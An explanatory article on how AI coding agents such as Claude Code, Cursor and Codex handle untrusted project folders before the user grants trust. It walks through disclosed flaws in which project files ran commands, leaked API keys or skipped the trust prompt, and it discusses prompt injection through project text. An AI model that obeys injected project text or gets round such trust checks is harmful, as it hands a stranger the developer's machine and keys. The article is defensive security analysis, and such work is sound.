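# What an AI agent may safely do before anyone has decided to trust its environment

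## The time between opening a project and trusting it

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's behalf. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and some agents work inside code editors such as Microsoft's VS Code. The model acts through tools, which are functions in the surrounding program that it can call to open a file, say, or run a command. A chat assistant can only reply with text, which a person must then copy into place. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model gathers context, acts and checks the result, and each step depends on what the model learned from the last. Developers start an agent in a folder, called the project or workspace, which is usually a repository tracked by the version-control program Git.

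Because the agent runs under the developer's own user account, it can reach more or less what the developer can. Anthropic's guide lists the project's files, Git's record of recent changes, and the terminal, through which the agent can run any command the developer could. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a paper on how institutions admit outside software, describes the editor as the place where source code, terminals, local credentials, cloud tools and internal repositories meet. Many of those credentials are keys, secret strings that let a program use an online service as the developer. On Linux, according to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps its own keys in a file that only the owner's account may open. This keeps out other users of the computer, but by itself it doesn't stop a program the agent starts, because that program also runs under the owner's account.

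Vendors do offer limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, by default, Codex blocks network access for the commands it runs and lets them write only in the project and in temporary folders. Reading is harder to confine. OpenAI documents a setting that makes chosen files unreadable, but Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, reports that as of April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on the computer regardless of how it was configured.

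An agent gathers context as soon as it starts because the model begins each session with no information about the project. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads instruction files, notes from earlier sessions and the names of available tools before the user types anything. An instruction file is a text file in the project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that guides the model. Without this context, the developer would have to start every session by explaining what language the project uses and how to run its tests. Some of this early inspection is also a precaution, as when Codex checks at launch whether the folder is under version control and recommends read-only permissions if it is not.

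### One start-up in seven steps

Suppose a developer downloads a stranger's repository to look into a bug and starts an agent inside it. The agent described below is hypothetical, and real products differ in the order of the steps and in which ones they skip.

| Step | What the agent does | Does the result depend on project-controlled files? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the project's top folder by looking upwards for a marker, such as Git's hidden folder | Yes, in that the marker belongs to the project |
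| 2 | Reads settings, first the user's and then the project's | Yes |
| 3 | Runs Git to learn the current branch | Yes, since Git also reads configuration kept inside the repository |
| 4 | Checks which tools are present | Yes, if the project's settings name the tools or their locations |
| 5 | Contacts the model provider to confirm the login | Only if the project's settings can change the address or the login |
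| 6 | Loads instruction files | Yes, entirely |
| 7 | Shows the trust prompt | No |

A project-controlled file is any file whose content comes from whoever wrote or altered the project, not from the user. Step 2 involves both project-controlled files and the user's own. For example, Claude Code reads one settings file from the user's home folder and another from the project. Anthropic notes that a team can check the project's file into source control and share it, so a stranger may have written it. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) considers a malicious maintainer, a contributor whose change arrives by pull request (a proposed edit that the maintainers accept), and an attacker who has compromised a package the project depends on. The paper studies agents after the developer has granted permission, but the same people can write the files that an agent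 reads beforehand.

An agent uses the trust prompt to ask the user, usually once per folder, whether they trust the project. The interval before consent runs from the agent's start to the user's answer. In the example, it includes the first six steps and the time the developer takes to answer. Designers can choose a different order. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes an agent, Bob, that asks before it loads any project-specific configuration. In headless mode, the agent runs without an interactive terminal, as in an automated build pipeline, so there may be nobody to ask.

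### Text, configuration and code

How much a project-controlled file can do depends on what a program does with it. Some content is only displayed, such as documentation or source code that someone has opened to read. Ordinary editors can treat this as safe. Theia IDE, an open-source editor, lets users browse and read an untrusted folder freely and restricts only the features that could run something or read sensitive content.

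Configuration changes how a program behaves. Many settings only control details such as indent width, but some contain the location of a program to run. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, the documentation for VS Code's trust feature, gives the example of a linter, a tool that checks code for mistakes. A project's settings can tell the editor where to find the linter, and if the path leads to a malicious program, the editor runs that program. A settings file can also specify a command directly, as a hook that the agent runs at a given event, such as the start of a session. Configuration can also list MCP servers, which are separate programs or services that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Starting a local MCP server means running a program.

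Test suites and install scripts (commands that a software package has the package manager run during installation) execute code directly, and few developers would mistake running them for reading files. Configuration causes more trouble because it looks like text but can indirectly cause code to run. Microsoft points out that even opening a terminal can execute code, since some shells run files they find in the current folder.

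Even reading a project's files can be unsafe when a language model does the reading, because the files may contain a prompt injection, which is text that steers the model away from what its user wants. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of AI agents, describes prompt injection as data that the agent was only meant to read but obeys as an instruction. A sentence in a project's documentation that is harmless when displayed on a screen may lead a model with terminal access to run a command. Microsoft therefore warns that any file an agent pulls into its context could in theory carry an injection, and VS Code's restricted mode, which limits the editor's features in projects that nobody has yet trusted, turns agents off.

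Instruction files are an awkward case because their purpose is to steer the model. They can set coding conventions, forbid libraries or name preferred tools. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes whether agents follow them as an open empirical question. That uncertainty does not protect users, who cannot count on an agent to ignore a hostile file.

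One proposed remedy, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model does not follow instructions in it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the attacker also chooses how the model interprets what it reads. The attacker can then choose an interpretation that undoes any marking, and the agent leaks exactly as it would have without it. Real models may well behave better, but the defence depends on the model treating marked text as intended, which the marks cannot guarantee. Before consent, it is therefore safer to treat text that reaches a model with tools as more like configuration than like text that is only displayed.

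### A test for the interval before consent

The working test is that, before consent, nothing in the project may cause a process to start, a message to leave the machine, a file to change or a permission to widen.

The important word is "cause". In the example, the developer starts the agent, and the agent runs Git at step 3 as part of its own routine, so that step passes, provided the repository cannot make Git start another program. The login check at step 5 passes if the agent would send the same message to the same address from any folder. Loading an instruction file into memory at step 6 also passes, but sending its contents to the model provider does not, because text from the project then leaves the machine and the model's reply may cause other effects.

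The test adapts an old idea from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a machine that several users share: one group does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. Let *w* be a sequence of commands and out(*w*, *u*) what user *u* sees once the machine has carried it out. Let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from group G struck out. Then G does not interfere with group H when

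out(*w*, *u*) = out(*p*(*w*), *u*)

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in H. Nobody has to trace how an influence might travel. It is enough to delete one party's actions and see whether anything changes for the other.

For a coding agent, the people who control the project stand in for G, and they act through its files. The comparison needs two start-ups on the same machine, one with the project as it came and one with inert files in its place. If the processes, outgoing messages, changed files or permissions differ because of what the project contained, the project has interfered. (Two clean runs cannot prove that no project ever would, since the definition covers every possible sequence.)

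Goguen and Meseguer also gave a conditional version of the rule, which applies only while some condition on the history holds. This suits a rule that ends when the user consents. In one of their examples, a user tries a command without permission, a second user grants the permission, and the first user tries again. Everyone must see what they would have seen if the first attempt had never happened. Applied to agents, this rules out early execution. It also means a project must not be able to store a permission before the user answers and have it take effect afterward.

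Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, covers a related problem in which information may pass from one side to another only through a go-between. The standard example is an encryption controller, in which the body of a message may reach the network only through the encryption device. The user's answer to the trust prompt is a similar go-between for the project and the machine. Rushby notes that the 1982 paper's method for such cases was incorrect, and credits later work by Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory one. The simpler definition is enough for the time before consent, when no permitted route exists yet.

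The analogy is inexact because noninterference covers everything the second group can see, whereas the working test covers only four effects. The test doesn't restrict what appears on screen, so an agent may show a different branch name for every project. The larger difference is that after consent, the project is supposed to influence the agent. A coding agent could never fix a bug if nothing in the code could affect it. Dongol calls noninterference too strong for useful agents generally, and gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's availability. Noninterference forbids that disclosure even though the owner intends it.

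Dongol's alternative compares the agent with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text, and counts only the leaks that the reference version lacks. In the worked examples, three agents each read an untrusted email and then a secret, but give up the ability to send messages at different points. The agent that gives it up after reading both can leak the secret. The agent that gives it up between the email and the secret can still leak whatever was already in its memory. Only the agent that gives it up before reading the email is secure for every model behaviour the analysis allows, assuming each injection is limited to a single call. By that standard, a trust prompt at step 7 comes late unless the agent has been running under tight limits since before step 2.

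Dongol's proofs concern agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. They exclude agents whose model chooses every call, which is how coding agents normally work, so they suggest a lesson about the order of steps but don't establish a theorem about coding agents.

### Trust, approval and sandboxing

Trusting a project is different from approving an action or running in a sandbox. Trust is a single decision about a folder and its contents, and it determines whether features that can execute the project's code are available. Approval concerns one action at a time, such as a particular command. A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on what a process may read, write or contact. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* treats approval and sandboxing as separate questions of whether an action can run without confirmation and which resources the process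 can reach once it does.

Approval prompts, sandboxes and folder trust do not substitute for one another. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before its file tools touch anything outside the starting folder, but Anthropic says this boundary is only a prompt. A shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that approving a command does not extend what a sandbox lets it reach. However, the sandbox for Copilot sessions in VS Code leaves outbound network access open unless someone configures it, and it does not cover the built-in file tools. Trusting a folder in VS Code can also allow more than the trust prompt suggests, because MCP servers listed in the folder's workspace configuration can then start without a separate trust prompt.

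Before consent, the difference between the model and the agent's own code matters a great deal, because approvals and sandboxes mostly govern actions the model initiates. OpenAI defines Codex's sandbox mode by what the agent can do when it executes model-generated commands. In the example start-up, the model has generated nothing by step 3. The agent's own code reads the settings and runs Git with the developer's full access, unless the maker has restricted those steps too. Without those restrictions, only the order in which the agent does things protects the developer.

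## VS Code and Cursor: one editor with the trust check on, one with it off

Code editors faced this problem several years before coding agents did. VS Code gets many of its features from extensions, add-on programs that anyone can write, and by 2021 some of them ran code they found in whatever folder the user had just opened. Microsoft responded that year with Workspace Trust, which applies a single trust decision to the whole folder. Anysphere built its AI code editor, Cursor, on the same code but left Workspace Trust off, so the same project can behave quite differently in the two editors.

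### One question in place of many

Chris Dias of the VS Code team explained the feature on Microsoft's blog in July 2021. Dias wrote that contributing to a project means trusting its authors, because ordinary work on it runs their code, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. A task that the editor runs before a debugging session could do something unrelated to the build. A small edit could also make the editor load a malicious linter from the project's dependency folder instead of the user's installed copy. In these cases the tools would be working as their makers intended. Dias said that nobody had yet carried out such an attack through VS Code, and credited outside experts with reporting new ways to attack as they arose.

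At first the team dealt with each opening separately, by adding a permission prompt at the point where the code would run. Dias compared this work to a game of Whack-a-Mole. The extension for Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, warned that JavaScript inside a notebook might run when the user viewed it. The extension for ESLint, a JavaScript linter, was worse because it ran as soon as the folder loaded. Its warning became VS Code's first modal dialog, a window that blocks everything else until the user responds. Users had to answer several slightly different questions about one project, and no answer covered the whole project.

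Workspace Trust replaced the separate prompts with one decision that extensions could also check. The user decides whether to trust the project's authors, because the editor can't determine whether code is malicious, where it came from or what the user plans to do with it. The user usually knows at least where it came from.

Before the large dialog that many users complained about, the team tried a design that quietly opened new folders in restricted mode and asked about trust only when a feature needed it. A mark on the settings icon, and later a new security icon, showed that the folder was untrusted. In testing, people missed the icons and ignored the notification, and very few granted trust that way. Participants in user studies thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. The team therefore decided to ask as soon as someone opened a folder. To make up for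 the interruption, the dialog let users trust a parent folder once, which covered everything inside it.

Dias personally worked differently, keeping trusted code in one folder and everything else in another, with the start-up question turned off so that unfamiliar projects opened directly in restricted mode. In June 2026, opening new folders in restricted mode became the default for everyone. According to the release notes for Visual Studio Code (2026), version 1.126 does this and shows a banner, so that people can look at the code before deciding whether to trust it. The same release removed a button for trusting the parent folder, because it looked just like the ordinary trust button beside it and people could easily trust more than they intended.

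The new default is close to the design that failed in 2021, but it uses a banner, which is harder to overlook than an icon. The release notes include no figures on whether people notice it. Starting in restricted mode is still safer than asking first, because a user who ignores the banner stays restricted, and nobody has to decide whether to trust code they haven't seen. Zed, another editor with AI features, also starts every project in restricted mode.

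### What restricted mode holds back

Restricted mode still lets the user read and edit text. It limits features through which a project could run code, and Microsoft's current documentation lists six such features.

| Feature | How a project could use it | What happens in restricted mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The project's own files define the commands | VS Code requires trust before it runs the tasks, or even lists them |
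| Debugging | Starting a session can launch programs | VS Code requires trust first |
| Terminal | Some shells run files from the current folder | VS Code requires trust first, unless the user has changed a setting |
| Project settings | Some contain the location of a program | VS Code ignores the project's values for those settings |
| Extensions | Many run code or depend on project files | They stay off or run with limits, unless their authors have declared full support |
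| AI agents | They can run commands and may read hostile text | They do not run |

Tasks are the feature attackers have used. A task is a named command, such as one that builds the program. Its definition sits in a settings folder inside the project, so everyone who downloads the repository receives it. The author can mark a task to run whenever someone opens the folder. This is convenient for developers who start the same tools every morning in their own projects, but it also lets a stranger choose a program that runs when a developer opens the stranger's project.

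Extensions needed a more elaborate arrangement because Microsoft did not write most of them. Under Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide*, each extension's author can declare full, limited or no support for untrusted folders. An extension with full support runs as usual, and one with no support stays off until the user trusts the folder. With limited support, the extension stays on, but its author disables the risky features and lists any settings that a hostile project could abuse. VS Code then gives the extension only the user's own value for each of those settings, as if the project had never set them. For those settings at least, VS Code puts Goguen and Meseguer's comparison into practice by deleting the project's input without changing anything for the user.

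If an author declares nothing, VS Code turns the extension off, unless it contains no program, as with a colour theme. The guide's questions for choosing a level include whether the extension treats anything in the folder as code, for example by loading a module from the project's dependencies, and whether the project can change a setting that affects what the extension executes. The name of the user's preferred shell is harmless if the extension only uses it to choose which help page to show, but the same kind of value could be dangerous as part of a command. Authors must also block a risky command, not just hide its button, because other code can still call it.

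The arrangement depends on extension authors being honest and careful. Microsoft warns that a malicious extension can ignore restricted mode, and users can override an extension's declaration if a favourite tool stops working. VS Code also gives full trust by default to a window with no folder open, and it automatically trusts certain managed environments, such as GitHub's hosted Codespaces. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in restricted mode that let an untrusted project run code before the user granted trust, and its advisory on a separate flaw describes the same consequence.

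VS Code keeps agents off until the developer trusts the project, which settles most questions about what they may do before consent. The same trust decision applies in VS Code's separate window for managing agents. A developer therefore can't ask the agent to look over a suspicious project before trusting it. The editor's own routine actions must still be secured separately. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that merely opening a folder could make VS Code's Git integration run a program specified by the project, until Microsoft fixed this in 2021.

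### The same task in Cursor

Cursor inherited both tasks and Workspace Trust from VS Code but left the trust check off. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025), published on 10 September, drew wide attention to the effect. If a project contained a task set to run on folder opening, Cursor ran it without a prompt as soon as a developer opened the project. The task had the developer's own access to files, keys and online accounts. Those keys often work on build systems and cloud services too, so the damage could spread beyond the developer's laptop.

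The task feature was working normally. In VS Code, with Workspace Trust on, the same task would have waited for the user to answer the trust prompt. Oasis advised Cursor users to turn Workspace Trust on, to consider a separate setting that stops automatic tasks, and to open unknown projects in a viewer or a disposable virtual machine.

Others had noticed the default earlier. Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch* described how just viewing a PHP file could start a program from the project. The project's settings specified the location of the tool that checks PHP code, and Cursor ran whatever was there. (Microsoft's documentation gives this setting as an example of those VS Code limits in untrusted folders.) Imperva then found that someone had raised the problem on GitHub in November 2023. A maintainer had replied that Workspace Trust was off by default and explained how to turn it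 on.

Cursor gave Oasis much the same answer and promised updated guidance. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reported its reason, which was that Workspace Trust disables AI and other features. By October 2025, Cursor had written in *Agent Security* that restricted mode breaks the features people typically use Cursor for, and had recommended a basic text editor for repositories they do not trust.

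In September 2026, Cursor's documentation still described Workspace Trust as disabled by default and still recommended the text editor. For companies, however, Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening*, from August 2026, recommends enforcing Workspace Trust on employees' machines but using restricted mode only for code they truly distrust, not for everyday repositories.

By default, Cursor requires the user's approval before running a terminal command the model proposes. But the task that ran when the folder was opened in Oasis's demonstration needed no approval, even though a stranger had written it and the user had not yet asked the editor to do anything.

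Cursor set out its general position in 2026, after the security firm Mindgard reported another way for a project to run a program when someone opened it. On Windows, the editor would run a file posing as Git in the project's top folder instead of the real Git. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* describes a "shared responsibility model". Customers decide which repositories to bring in, and flaws that depend on a malicious repository generally fall outside Cursor's bug bounty, which rewards researchers for reports. The company offered Workspace Trust to customers who expect to handle such repositories. It also accepted blame for not replying to the researcher promptly.

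In August 2026 Cursor fixed the flaw anyway. From version 3.13.25, the editor itself locates Git and rejects any candidate program inside the open folder. The fix works without a prompt and without inconveniencing the user, because the project can no longer influence which program runs.

### A command that ran ahead of the prompt

Cursor also makes a command-line agent, which does show a trust prompt when a user starts it interactively in a new project. On 10 August 2026, Manifold Security disclosed that the agent could run a command from the project before that prompt appeared. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, for Infosecurity Magazine, that the flaw affected people who used the agent's worktree option.

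A worktree is a separate checkout of the repository, meant to keep the agent's changes away from the files the developer is working on. A fresh checkout contains no compiled code, so by default the agent ran a setup step. It took the command from a configuration file that came with any ordinary download of the repository. It passed the command to a shell without checking it against a list of permitted commands, and before the user had said whether the project was trustworthy.

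Francisco Rosales, an engineer at Manifold, found the flaw, and the firm reported it on 20 July. On 23 July Cursor released a build that moved the setup command behind the trust prompt. On 29 July it closed the report as "informative", meaning it had no security impact. Cursor published no advisory, and its July changelog does not mention the build. When Manifold published on 10 August, it said a related gap in the agent's sandbox was still open.

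According to Manifold, Cursor closed the report because an attacker would need the user to clone or open a hostile repository, and because the report did not demonstrate a bypass of workspace trust. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. Cursor's first reason would also be an argument against having any trust prompt, since a prompt is only useful when the repository might be hostile.

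Cursor's point about bypassing trust is correct only in a narrow sense. The project did not forge the user's answer or suppress the question, but its command started before the user could respond. This clearly fails the working test, and Cursor itself fixed the problem by changing the order. The company had treated a similar flaw as serious in 2025, when a file in the same settings folder could start an attacker's tool server as the user opened the project. That flaw received a high severity score of 8.8. Five months after it was fixed, the worktree option introduced the same weakness. An advisory would at least have reached people still running the older builds.

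### Fake job assignments and the case for Cursor's default

Oasis and Imperva published only demonstrations, but in January 2026 Jamf Threat Labs described real attacks on developers that used the task feature. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026), the attackers often presented a repository as part of a recruitment process or a technical assignment. When the victim opened it in VS Code and accepted the trust prompt, the editor processed the project's task file. On a Mac, the task started a background process that downloaded and ran more code and could continue after the victim closed the editor.

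The danger that Oasis described is real, although Jamf's victims were using the editor with the check on. A person who thinks a job depends on the assignment has a strong reason to click yes, and would probably have to run the code at some point anyway, which limits what any prompt can do. But Jamf's findings cannot show how often the prompt works, because people who declined it would not appear in a report about successful attacks.

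Daniel Imms, who works on VS Code, defended the prompt in a Hacker News discussion of the report. He argued that Workspace Trust was the protection and that the victims had waived it. He said turning off automatic tasks would not protect someone who trusts a malicious project, because trust enables many other ways to run code. Some commenters doubted that people understand the choice. One had used VS Code for years without knowing exactly what restricted mode was, and another complained that warning users only that the editor "may" execute files reads like boilerplate. Imms answered that "may" is accurate because the editor cannot determine in advance what every extension will do.

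He did accept that people often open a folder in a hurry, to read a log or make one edit. He suggested opening temporary and system folders in restricted mode without asking, and said the team planned to change the default for automatic tasks in version 1.109. But he highly doubted that VS Code would ever open everything in restricted mode, because this would confuse people and change the product too much. About five months later, version 1.126 made restricted mode the default for new folders.

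Cursor's reason for leaving the check off deserves some weight, and much of the evidence for it comes from Microsoft, whose 2021 tests found that people blamed themselves when restricted mode disabled features. Cursor has more to lose than VS Code did then, because people choose it for the AI features that restricted mode removes. If people have to answer yes to the trust prompt to get a working product, many will learn to do so without reading it. The prompt in Cursor's command-line agent already irritates some users. In a forum request from June 2026, *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a developer who works across many folders asked for a way to trust them all in advance.

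Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, said in CSO's *Cursor's autorun lets hackers execute arbitrary code* that fast-growing products often sacrifice secure defaults for speed.

The usability evidence supports asking fewer questions, but not running a stranger's task without asking. VS Code already lets people trust a parent folder once, which is roughly what the Cursor user wanted. Cursor could also keep its AI features on while blocking automatic tasks, because the setting Oasis recommended controls them separately. A developer who wanted the task could still start it by hand, and nobody would see an extra prompt. Imms is right that this would not make a malicious project safe to trust, but it would protect someone who had opened the folder only to read it and had not yet trusted anything.

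Even if Cursor blocked workspace tasks, its agent would still be exposed to prompt injection, because it can read files without approval. But that attack requires the user to give the agent something to do, and the agent's terminal commands need approval by default.

Following Cursor's advice to use a basic text editor for untrusted code would prevent the attack. But to do so, developers have to judge a project before opening it, when they know least about it, and have to know that Cursor's default differs from VS Code's. Imperva noted that people who switch from VS Code can bring their extensions and settings with them, and they could easily assume that the trust check carries over too.

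## Claude Code: project settings read before the trust question

Most of the project files that caused trouble in Cursor belonged to the underlying editor, but Claude Code has its own settings file. Outside researchers reported five flaws in how the agent handled this file, and Anthropic had fixed them all by March 2026. Four either let a project's settings take effect before the user answered the trust prompt or stopped the prompt from appearing. The fifth concerned the prompt's wording.

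### What a shared settings file can do

Anthropic tells teams to commit the project's settings file to their repository, so that everyone who clones it gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. But Donenfeld and Vanunu, researchers at the security firm Check Point, point out in *Caught in the Hook* (2026) that anyone who can commit to the repository can change those settings for everyone else. A pull request can hide such a change among ordinary code, and reviewers rarely check settings as closely as code because they think of them as metadata.

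If the project's settings file and the user's own set the same option, Claude Code uses the project's value unless a higher-priority source, such as an employer's central policy, overrides it. This matters little for the on-screen tips, but at the time of these disclosures a project could also control several options that affected the developer's whole machine.

Teams use hooks for jobs that must always happen, such as formatting a file after each edit, because the model doesn't choose whether they run. A separate project file lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one, and the settings file could approve those servers all at once or by name. The settings file could also set environment variables, the named values that programs look up as they run, including the one that contains the address to which Claude Code sends its requests.

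The settings file could also specify a key helper, a command whose output the agent uses as its credential. Companies use key helpers when their keys expire quickly. Finally, the file could set the permission mode, which determines how much the agent may do without asking. In the most permissive mode, bypassPermissions, the agent runs everything without asking.

The table lists the flaws in the order of the versions that fixed them. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.

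| Flaw | What happened before the user answered | Reported | Fixed | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks without a clear warning | Nothing from the project ran | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 1.0.87 |
| Servers approved by the project (CVE-2025-59536) | A command from the project ran | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 1.0.111 |
| Early requests (CVE-2026-21852) | The user's API key went to an address the project chose | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025, according to Check Point | 2.0.65 |
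| Key helper and hooks | Commands from the project ran | No date given | By 16 December 2025 | 2.0.71 |
| Skipped trust prompt (CVE-2026-33068) | The prompt never appeared | No date given | By 19 March 2026 | 2.1.53 |

### Hooks that ran after an uninformed yes

Donenfeld and Vanunu began with a harmless hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they ran Claude Code in the project, the trust prompt appeared, with a warning about reading files and a note that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They took this to mean that the agent would ask again before running anything, as it does when the model proposes a shell command. When they accepted, the calculator opened at once without a further prompt, and the session looked normal. They then showed that a hook could give an attacker remote control of the machine in the same way.

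Nothing ran until the user had answered the trust question, so this flaw falls outside the period before consent and the agent passed the working test. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory in a public database, attributes the flaw to the warning, which did not properly explain that accepting would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Anthropic rewrote the warning, but hooks still ran once the user accepted. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* lists every version before 1.0.87 as vulnerable and rates the flaw as high severity.

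Anthropic treated unclear wording as a security flaw and published an advisory for it. Cursor's response a year later was much weaker, even though the command in that case ran before the user had answered.

### Servers that the project approved for itself

Anthropic's new prompt explicitly warned that commands in the project's MCP file might run. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this warning would make it much harder to persuade a user to accept, so they looked for a way to run a command without the user answering the prompt.

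The researchers found the problem in the two settings that approve MCP servers. These settings let a developer who clones the team's repository get its database or GitHub tools without any manual set-up. The researchers listed a fake server whose start command opened the calculator, and approved it in the project's own settings. When they started Claude Code, the command ran immediately, and the calculator appeared on top of the trust prompt before they had answered it.

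Claude Code accepted the project's settings as the user's approval of the server without waiting for the user to say whether they trusted the folder. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) attributes the flaw to a bug in the trust prompt's implementation and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10.

According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, the fix prevents a server from starting before the user approves it, whatever the project's settings contain. Anthropic now documents that, until the user trusts the folder, Claude Code ignores an approval in the shared project file but accepts the same approval from the user's own settings file. The rule also covers two commands that display information about a project's servers. Otherwise, a developer who only wanted to see which servers a project listed could have started one before approving it.

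### Requests that left before the answer

Donenfeld and Vanunu found the next flaw while trying to observe the agent's traffic. They changed the variable that sets where Claude Code sends its requests, to route them through a monitoring program on their own computer. The agent sent several requests before they could respond to the trust prompt, and each contained their full API key in readable form.

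An attacker could therefore put a different address in a project's settings and collect the key of anyone who started Claude Code there, without the user accepting anything. The project didn't have to run a command, because Claude Code sent the key to that address as part of its normal start-up.

Someone who stole a developer's key could run up charges on the account, or use up its credit so that the owner's work stopped. Anthropic lets developers group their keys into workspaces, and every key in a workspace can reach the files stored there, so a single stolen key might expose a whole team's files. The service blocks direct downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got round this by having Claude make a copy, which they could download. The thief could also delete or add files. An assessment dated 21 January 2026 in MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852*, the official catalogue entry, recorded no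 exploitation.

The early requests disclosed project text even when nobody had tampered with the address. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported that the requests seemed to be preparing the session, and that they included names of files in the repository and recent commit messages, the short notes in which developers describe their changes. In an ordinary project this text went to Anthropic, the recipient the user expected, but it went before the user had agreed to let the agent work in the folder. A developer who started the agent in the wrong folder, saw the prompt and declined would already have sent some of this text.

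Unlike a plain login check, these requests failed the working test in two ways, because the project could affect both what they contained and where they were sent. If Anthropic had only stopped projects from changing the address, it would have protected the key, but the file names and commit messages would still have left the machine. Donenfeld and Vanunu report a broader fix, in which Claude Code makes no API requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. This probably adds a short delay, because the agent can't prepare the session while the user reads the prompt.

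### A key helper and another look at hooks

In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry of Sonar, a company that makes code-analysis tools, started from a log of the files Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before showing the trust prompt. One result was that Git could run a program chosen by the project. Another concerned Claude Code's own settings.

The key helper, a setting that holds a command for fetching a key, was the clearest case. At start-up, before showing the trust prompt, the agent read the project's settings and passed the helper's command to the system's shell. A helper in the project's file overrode one in the user's global settings. A company might use the option to fetch a short-lived key from a secure store, but the agent would run any command placed there.

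Nizry adds that a project could also make a hook run before the prompt, whereas Check Point's hook ran only after the user said yes. Anthropic's clearer warning from August did not protect users from Nizry's hook, because the command could run before they had read the warning.

Anthropic fixed both routes in version 2.0.71, so that they run only after the trust prompt. Nizry says these fixes were out by 16 December 2025. That doesn't fit well with Check Point's timeline, which dates the fix for the early requests to 28 December, because MITRE's record lists that fix in 2.0.65, an earlier version. The 28 December date may be when Anthropic confirmed the fix or closed the report.

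The reports also show how hard it was to find every action that ran before the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed the server approvals in September. In November it disclosed another way to run code before the prompt, through the package manager Yarn, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025). Disclosures of the early requests and the key helper followed. Each fix held back particular actions, and researchers kept finding others.

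### A project that could switch off the prompt

In the earlier cases the user saw a trust prompt, even if it came too late. With CVE-2026-33068, a malicious project could prevent the prompt from appearing. The security firm Cantina found the flaw and describes it in *Repository settings can skip the workspace trust prompt*.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's account of what happened when a user opened a project. Claude Code worked out the permission mode from the settings files, including the project's, before it decided whether to show the trust prompt. If the project's file selected bypassPermissions, Claude Code silently skipped the prompt, and the session began in a permissive mode that the user had not agreed to.

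The shortcut was probably meant for users who had deliberately turned off permission checks themselves and might see little point in another question. But Claude Code combined the user's settings with the project's before deciding whether to ask, and it checked only the combined result. It therefore treated a mode set by a stranger in the project's settings as if the user had chosen it.

The advisory classes the flaw as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, a category in a standard list of software weaknesses. Claude Code decided whether to ask if the user trusted a project by reading the project's own settings file, which the user had not yet been asked to trust. It keeps a record of trusted folders in a separate file in the user's home folder. It could have decided from that record and the user's own choices, and read the project's settings later.

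The category would suit the server flaw just as well, since Claude Code relied on the project's file to decide whether the user had approved a server. GitLab's entry for that flaw lists it under code injection instead, and NVD's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, lists the early requests under insufficiently protected credentials. Those labels describe the harm accurately but not the common cause, so a developer who searched by category for earlier mistakes of this kind would not have found the three together.

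Anthropic describes the consequences in fairly restrained terms, saying that skipping the prompt made it easier for an attacker's repository to use the agent's tools without the user's explicit consent. GitLab rates the severity at 8.8 and OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) rates it at 7.7, but they use different versions of the scoring system, so the gap doesn't reflect a disagreement about the facts.

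A similar error appeared soon after the fix. Claude Code decided whether to trust a worktree by reading a small Git file that gives the location of the main repository's data. GitLab reports that the agent did not check the file's contents. A malicious project could include a file that pointed to a folder the victim had already trusted, and Claude Code would skip the prompt and run the project's hooks immediately. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's location. According to Intruder, the flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, and Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.84.

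In the worktree case, Claude Code did check the user's own record of trusted folders, but it let the project determine which entry to look up. Reading the user's record first is therefore not enough if the project can influence which entry the agent reads.

### Warning, moving and refusing

Anthropic made three kinds of repair: it added a warning to the prompt, moved actions to after the prompt, and refused to accept certain settings from project files.

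The warning was the fix for Check Point's hook. It still lets teams share hooks, and it suits a problem of poor information. But it only works if people read it, and it can't help with anything that happens before they do. A redesign can also easily remove it. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) reports that from version 2.1 the prompt no longer included the warning about MCP servers.

Delaying an action until the person trusts the folder protects people who decline or haven't decided. It also keeps the shared setting useful, because the team's servers and helpers start normally once a colleague has trusted the folder. This was the fix for the server approvals and for Sonar's findings on project settings.

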